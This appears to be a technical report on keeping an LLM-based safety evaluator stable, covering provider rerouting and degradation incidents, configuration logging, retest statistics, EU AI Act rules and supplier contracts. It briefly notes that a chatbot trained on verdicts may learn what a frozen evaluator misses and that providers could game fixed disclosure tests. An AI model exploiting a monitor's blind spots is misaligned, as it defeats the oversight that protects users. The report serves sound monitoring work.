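The reason isn't in the log, but it could have been an OpenAI policy. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026) describes how OpenAI rerouted requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 when it considered them a high cybersecurity risk. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes what appears to be a statement from OpenAI that it still planned to add notifications.

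This kind of rerouting is worse for an evaluator than a random fault because answers that contain working malware are the most likely to trigger it. The weaker model would then judge the most dangerous material, while the model the company had chosen judged the rest. Harmless test prompts would never reveal the switch, and the company could find it in its records only if it had saved the model name returned with each response, as this user did.

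In the API, by contrast, requests that trigger OpenAI's safeguards can return an error with the code "cyber_policy", according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. An error is easier to notice than a substitute model, but repeated flags can also lead OpenAI to suspend access, in some cases for the whole organisation. A company that screens a chatbot for malware could lose access to its evaluator because routine screening triggered the safeguards. OpenAI also warns customers in its access programme for cybersecurity work that the model behind an alias can change and depends on their level of access, so two customers could reach different models through the same alias on the same day.

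### Complaints without a clear cause

After OpenAI launched gpt-5-codex in September 2025, more and more users said Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's team found several small problems but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. A bug in constrained sampling, a method of forcing output into a required format, made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Many evaluators use a similar method to return verdicts in JSON.

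Part of the decline came from an increase in long sessions. When a session grew long enough, Codex summarised the conversation and started again from the summary, and performance fell each time. A company whose chatbot conversations grew longer could see the same pattern and might wrongly blame the provider for changing the model.

The investigation also illustrates how much can vary behind one model name. The team removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), and was removing 80 more, to simplify the path between a user's request and the processor. It also found that one version of the interface had added two newline characters to each request, which few customers could have discovered for themselves. The team concluded that the extra characters made no difference to performance.

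In May 2026, Codex users complained again, this time about GPT-5.5. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status timeline, shows that OpenAI began investigating on 15 May and had applied a fix about eight hours later. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) quotes the head of Codex as saying that two issues could explain about 48 hours of degraded performance. OpenAI did not publish a postmortem or say what the issues were. Based on that statement, a company could have set aside two days of verdicts but could not have worked out which types of verdict were at risk.

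Incidents of this kind also occur in the API. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered the two main interfaces for calling its models and the interface for batch jobs. In its first notice, OpenAI gave no cause and did not specify whether answers had become worse or only slower. OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol in November to customers who were leaving GPT-5. A company that had already moved its evaluator to this model would have had to decide that morning whether to keep using the evaluator's verdicts, delay its chatbot release or send the answers to human reviewers.

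## How to pin and control the version of an AI evaluator

A company that first thinks about changes to its evaluator on the morning of an incident will probably decide under pressure from a release date. A written procedure lets it make most of the decisions earlier:

1. Record the evaluator's full configuration.
2. Fix every part of it that the company controls.
3. Log the configuration with every verdict.
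4. Test for changes on a schedule.
5. When a test or a notice indicates a change, stop relying on new verdicts.
6. Work out what the change could affect, and retest the evaluator.
7. Decide how much earlier evidence still applies and what to do about recent verdicts.
8. Before the provider retires the model, run its replacement alongside it.

The same steps apply when the company itself makes the change, for example by editing the grading instructions.

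### The configuration record

| Item | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Model | The identifier in the request and the one in the response |
| Provider and host | Company, endpoint address, region and API version |
| Numerical precision | The format, or "not disclosed" |
| Instructions | Full text of the system prompt and grading instructions |
| Settings | Every value, including reasoning effort and maximum length |
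| Filters | Which ones are on, how strict they are, and what a blocked request returns |
| The company's own code | Version of the software that sends requests and reads verdicts |
| Dates | First and last use, expected retirement, and when the company saved the provider's documents |

An entry such as "not disclosed" is better than a blank, because an assessor can then tell whether a detail was unknown or overlooked. The company's own code is easy to forget, but it determines which replies count as harmful.

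The company can calculate a content hash of the parts it holds, as Replicate does for its hosted versions. With each verdict, it should record this hash, the time, the model name in the response, the provider's request number and, where the API returns one, the system fingerprint (a code for the serving configuration). It also needs to keep the chatbot's answer and the evaluator's raw reply, or it can't judge the answer again later. At 2,000 verdicts a day and six kilobytes each, these records take up about four gigabytes a year. That is cheap to store, but privacy rules may limit how long the company can keep users' conversations.

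### Four strengths of pinning

| Method | Changes it excludes | Changes that remain possible | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alias | None | Anything, including a different model | A record that mixes several models |
| Dated snapshot | New weights under the same name, if the provider keeps its promise | Filters, routing, serving software, hardware and retirement | Moving to a new model at retirement |
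| Content-hashed hosted version | New weights and changes to the code packaged with them | The host's hardware, and withdrawal of the service | A smaller choice of models |
| Self-hosted open weights | Every change by a provider or host | The company's own updates | Hardware, staff and possibly a weaker model |

An alias suits work in which nobody relies on earlier results. Abraham and Bucknall note that on Google's Vertex AI, the auto-updated alias of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. An evaluator in a safety case should at least be pinned to a snapshot.

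Self-hosting gives the company a file that it can compare with an archived copy, as engineers do with a compiler. However, the company also has to control the rest of the system. Chauvin and colleagues list the CUDA version (Nvidia's software for running programs on its processors), the choice of processor and compiler optimisations among the things that can affect a model's output, so even a security patch to a driver counts as a change. Renting one processor all year at an assumed $3 an hour would also cost about $26,000, though the company could reduce this by turning it off when there is nothing to judge.

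A sensible compromise is to use a closed snapshot as the main evaluator and a small self-hosted model as a fixed reference. If the two start to disagree more often, the company can resend old answers to the hosted evaluator to check whether it has changed. The reference model will also remain available after the provider has retired two or three snapshots.

### What the company can fix

The company should set every value explicitly, even when it wants the default, because the provider can change a default without changing the model. It should store the instructions in a version-control system and require a second person to approve each edit. Somebody bypassed xAI's review process for Grok's system prompt, so the software should also refuse to run instructions whose hash nobody has approved.

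A blocked or unreadable reply should count as "no verdict" and go to a human reviewer. If the provider offers an optional filter, the company should decide whether to use it and record the choice. The company should also change one thing at a time. If it rewrites its prompt on the day it moves to a new snapshot, it won't know which change caused a new miss.

### A schedule for testing

The company needs a cheap test that runs often and a more relevant one that runs less often. The cheap test can use border inputs, which are prompts for which two candidates for the model's first output token are almost equally likely. Chauvin and colleagues found such inputs with fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the live services they tested. The company should find its border inputs and record a baseline on the day its reviewers start checking verdicts, because a baseline recorded a month later may come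 from a model that has already changed.

The more relevant test is to resend answers that people have already labelled. The test should cover every type of harm the company cares about and use the real grading instructions, so that its requests pass through the same filters and routing as ordinary requests. It should also include harmless answers, because otherwise an evaluator that calls everything harmful would pass. About 460 harmless answers are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of around 5% to within two percentage points.

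Some useful signals are free and easy to track, such as the share of unreadable replies, the share of blocked requests, the share of answers judged harmful and the average length of a reply. If two replies in 2,000 are normally unreadable and one day 20 are, something has changed.

How often to test depends on how many verdicts the company is willing to have in doubt if a test finds a change. At 2,000 verdicts a day, a change could affect up to 14,000 verdicts between weekly tests, 2,000 between daily tests and about 83 between hourly tests.

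Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 88 a year. The company can reduce this to about one by immediately repeating any positive test and acting only if the second result is also positive, provided that the two tests are independent.

### Suspending reliance and assessing the change

The rest of the procedure begins after a confirmed alarm, a notice from the provider, an unexpected model name in a response, an incident on the provider's status page, an edit by the company, or a major update to the chatbot.

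While reliance is suspended, the evaluator can keep judging answers, and the company can keep blocking those it labels harmful, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a miss. But nobody should treat a "harmless" label as a reason to skip human review or approve a release. The company has to plan for the extra work. At a minute per answer, reading 2,000 answers a day takes 33 hours, which requires more than four full-time reviewers. Delaying a release for two days may be cheaper than paying for that review.

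The company should look for the cause in its own change log first, because that takes minutes, and then in the provider's changelog and status page. How much it has to retest depends on what it finds:

| What changed | Evidence that still applies | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's code for reading verdicts | All stored replies from the model | Run the corrected code on the stored replies |
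| A filter for one type of content | Results for other types of content | Resend the labelled answers of that type and count missing verdicts |
| Serving software, precision or hardware | The human labels, plus old results if a comparison shows close agreement | Resend all the labelled answers |
| Weights | The human labels | Resend all the labelled answers |
| Grading instructions | Labels that are still correct under the new definition | Relabel the rest, then resend everything |
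| The chatbot | Results for kinds of answer it still produces | Collect and label new answers |
| Something unknown | The human labels | Treat the evaluator as a new model |

The row for filters applies only if the provider has described the change accurately. Checking a small random sample of the other answers is an easy way to test this.

### How many cases a retest needs

Before retesting, the company should write down the miss rate it needs to rule out and the number of misses it will accept. By the formula for clean records, 299 checks without a miss support an upper bound of 1%, and 2,995 support 0.1%, both at 95% confidence. The requirement rises if the company accepts misses:

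| Misses accepted | Checks for a 1% bound | Checks for a 0.1% bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,290 |

The company's 3,000 labelled answers are therefore just enough to restore its original bound if the new version catches them all. If it misses one, the bound is about 0.16%, and the company has to put that figure in its safety case or label more answers.

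If a team decides to extend the test only after seeing a miss, it can no longer claim 95% confidence. Suppose it plans 299 checks, finds one miss and continues to 473. A version with a true miss rate of 1% could then pass with either no misses in 299 checks or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Trying several candidates causes a similar problem. If five models each independently miss 0.1% of harmful answers, there is about a 23% chance that at least one passes all 2,995 checks. Adjusting the prompt until the new version catches every stored answer is worse, because those answers can then no longer be used to test the prompt. The company could use 600 answers for adjustments and hold back the other 2,400 for testing, which would support a bound of 0.12% on the miss rate.

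Checking whether a new version is worse than the old one requires a different calculation. Suppose the old version misses 2% of harmful answers and the company wants to detect a rise to 4%. It uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means a false alarm one time in 20 if the versions are equally good. It also wants 80% power, or a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If each version judges different answers, each needs about 1,140. If both judge the same answers, the number depends on how far their misses overlap:

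| Misses by the two versions on the same answers | Labelled answers needed |
| --- | --- |
| Unrelated | About 1,140 in total |
| The new version catches half of the old misses and adds new ones | About 780 |
| The new version repeats every old miss and adds new ones | About 390 |

Even in the worst of these cases, the company has to label one set of answers instead of two. In the best case, 390 answers should contain about eight that only the new version misses. If the versions differ on at least six answers and the new one is wrong on all of them, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a fair coin lands the same way six times in a row only once in 32 attempts.

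### Verdicts issued before the alarm

Suppose the company resends its labelled answers every Monday. The test on 2 November is clean, but the one on 9 November shows that the evaluator has become worse. The evaluator issued 14,000 verdicts between the two tests. The company doesn't know when the change happened, so it should assume the change came right after the clean test and treat all 14,000 verdicts as unsupported.

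If 3% of the chatbot's 14,000 answers (420) are harmful and the evaluator missed 10% of those throughout the week, it passed 42 harmful answers among roughly 13,600. Reviewers who read a random 299 of the passed answers would have only about a 60% chance of finding any of the 42. If they found none, the 95% upper bound on the share of harmful answers among those passed would be 1%, or about 136 answers.

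It would be better to send all 13,600 to an evaluator that has passed its retest and have people read only the answers it flags. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, they would read about 310 answers, hardly more work than the random sample, and would find nearly all of the 42.

Other evidence may narrow the period. If hourly tests with borderline inputs date the change to Thursday afternoon, the company could accept the verdicts from Monday to Thursday morning, but only if the cause is something those tests can detect. They might miss a new filter, so the log of blocked requests is better evidence of when one was added.

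A test can also miss a fault. Anthropic's routing fault affected so few requests at first that a customer's tests could easily have missed it for weeks. If the provider later publishes an earlier start date for the fault, the company should extend the period it treats as affected back to that date.

The company should review any chatbot release it approved during the week. It can leave the release in place while it rejudges the answers, restrict it to fewer users, or withdraw it if the retest reveals dangerous misses. The choice should depend on the potential harm, and the company should preferably write down its rule for choosing before it has a release to defend.

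### Running two versions side by side

Before the old evaluator is retired, the company can compare it with the new one on new answers as well as stored ones. It sends each new answer to both evaluators, and people review the answers where the verdicts differ. At 2,000 answers a day, both evaluators would judge the same 60,000 answers in 30 days. If they disagreed on 1%, reviewers would have 600 to read.

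Suppose 15 of the 600 turn out to be harmful answers, 12 caught only by the new version and 3 caught only by the old one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so the company has fairly good evidence that the new version is better overall. It should still look at the 3 that the new version missed, in case they all belong to a type of harm that its chatbot often produces.

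This comparison can't detect harmful answers that both versions pass, so the company also needs to use its labelled set or have people read some of the answers the versions agree on.

During the overlap, the company can treat an answer as harmful if either version flags it. This catches harmful answers that the old version flags and the new one misses, but it doubles the number of requests and produces more false alarms. The company can also go back to the old version until it is retired, which is a good reason to switch weeks before the deadline.

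### When providers should have to disclose a change

The company could avoid much of this detective work if providers disclosed every relevant change. Existing rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them. Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace these terms with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
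| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark or in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable shift in replies to a large set of prompts, or in how often output has the required structure | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computation per answer or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

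The component trigger would help the company most, because outside tests are poor at detecting changes to filters and routing. It would have covered the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt, but not the compiler bug, which Anthropic didn't know about at first. A drift test might have detected the bug if the provider had run the test on the affected servers.

The main weakness of the proposal, which Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge, is that providers could game it. A provider that knows the test prompts can keep the model's replies to them stable while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

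A provider could also split a large change into small ones. If the threshold is five points and each version is compared only with the one before, four successive drops of four points would add up to 16 without any disclosure. Comparing every version with a fixed baseline would prevent this. The component trigger doesn't depend on a score, so it is harder to game this way, but outsiders would struggle to prove that a provider had failed to disclose a change.

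Somebody also has to choose the tests and thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall offer only illustrative ones and expect providers to resist because of the cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes. For evaluators, the tests would need to include judging tasks, because a model can become worse at recognising harm in another model's answers while its own refusals stay the same.

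### What the EU's rules require when a model changes

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models that companies use as evaluators. *Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date, give it to the authorities on request, and make information available to businesses that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. An evaluator for internal use may not count as such a system. A company that also builds its chatbot on the model has a stronger claim to the information. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

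The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) is part of a voluntary code that providers can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to updating their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keeping earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. If a business needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, signatories must answer its request within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

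The chapter's standard form leaves out much of what the company needs. Businesses receive the model's name, the names of its public versions and its release date. The form also has a field for required hardware, but a provider that offers the model through an API can enter "N/A". Evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash or the endpoint's address, goes only to the authorities. The chapter sets no period of advance notice for changes. It gives businesses access only to the latest documentation, so the company should save each edition it receives.

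The law applies stricter rules to models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keep a Model Report explaining why they consider those risks acceptable, and to update it when they have reason to believe that a change has materially undermined the explanation. The chapter's examples of such changes include further post-training, access to more tools and more computation per answer.

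If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update contains a changelog with a version number and date. The company wants this information, but the provider sends it to the AI Office, within five business days of confirming the update. The public gets a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. An update that made an evaluator miss more medical misinformation would probably not count as a systemic risk.

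The EU also defines a model more broadly than engineers define a version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, because techniques such as distillation and quantisation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Two snapshots of an evaluator could therefore legally count as the same model even if they disagree on a third of their verdicts.

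According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, outsiders who modify a model become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. A company that fine-tunes its evaluator on a few thousand labelled answers will be far below that threshold. The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the threshold does not apply to the original provider, which can retrain a model as heavily as it likes without creating a new model.

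The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a channel through which businesses that build on a model can report its provider. The company could use this channel if a provider refused to supply current documentation, but notice before a change would be much more useful.

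### What to put in a supplier contract

The company therefore has to get advance notice and technical details by contract. It should ask the provider to:

- serve a named snapshot, and disclose its precision, default filters and any instructions that the provider adds
- give notice of planned changes to any of these, with a version and an effective date
- report emergency changes and faults promptly, with start and end times and the affected request numbers
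- return an error instead of sending a request to a different model
- keep the old and new versions available together for an agreed period
- let the company test the service and show the results to its assessors.

The notice period should be long enough for a retest. Resending stored answers and reading the disagreements may take a week. If the company needs 2,995 newly labelled harmful answers, it has to label about 50 a day to finish within the 60 days' notice that Anthropic promises.

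The clause on errors would prevent a weaker model from judging the most dangerous answers. With the request numbers, the company could identify the affected verdicts instead of doubting a month of them.

A large customer may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small one usually has to accept the standard contract. It can still compare providers' terms before choosing one, and buy the same model from a host with better terms. If no provider offers acceptable terms, the company can host an open model itself or make a weaker claim in its safety case.

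### The case against freezing

Some engineers would object that this work preserves an outdated tool. A pinned evaluator keeps its known faults, because any fix to the weights arrives in a new snapshot. It may also fall behind the chatbot, as newer versions of the chatbot produce kinds of answer the evaluator was never checked on. People who want harmful answers have more time to learn what a frozen evaluator misses, and the chatbot may learn this too if the company trains it on the verdicts. The provider will eventually retire the snapshot in any case, often within 18 months.

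Delaying the switch to a better evaluator can do harm. Suppose the pinned version misses 1% of harmful answers and its successor would miss 0.2%. With 420 harmful answers a week, the pinned version would miss about four a week and the new one fewer than one. A company that spent six months debating the switch would let through about 87 more harmful answers than one that switched immediately.

This is a good argument against keeping one snapshot for as long as possible, but it doesn't justify using an alias. The company in the example only knows that the successor is better because somebody tested it, and an alias would have switched before the test. The company should still replace its evaluator regularly, and pinning lets it choose when.

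If a provider expects to keep a snapshot for at least a year, the company could start testing a successor in month eight, switch in month ten and keep the old version for comparison until the provider retires it. The company should also keep a list of the evaluator's known faults and add recent chatbot answers to the labelled set every few months. If it finds a dangerous fault between planned replacements, it can immediately add a second evaluator for that type of harm.

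Regular replacement is affordable because the human labels remain valid when the model changes. If each of the 3,000 stored answers takes 1,500 tokens to judge, a full retest uses 4.5 million tokens, which costs about $23 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Labelling 3,000 new answers at two minutes each would take 100 hours. Even one day of an engineer's time spent arguing that an update was too small to matter would cost more than the retest, and the argument would be less convincing than the test result. So when only the model has changed and the stored answers still resemble what the chatbot produces, the company should run the full retest.

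Preserving part of the old record is worthwhile when the company can't reuse its answers or when each test is expensive. If an evaluator runs tools for an hour before each verdict, the company might not be able to afford 2,995 new tests. A company that has to delete users' conversations after 30 days and finds ten harmful answers a day never has more than about 300 to resend, which supports a bound of only 1%. It could build a permanent set from answers that its own testers provoke, but it would have to show that those answers resemble the ones real users get.
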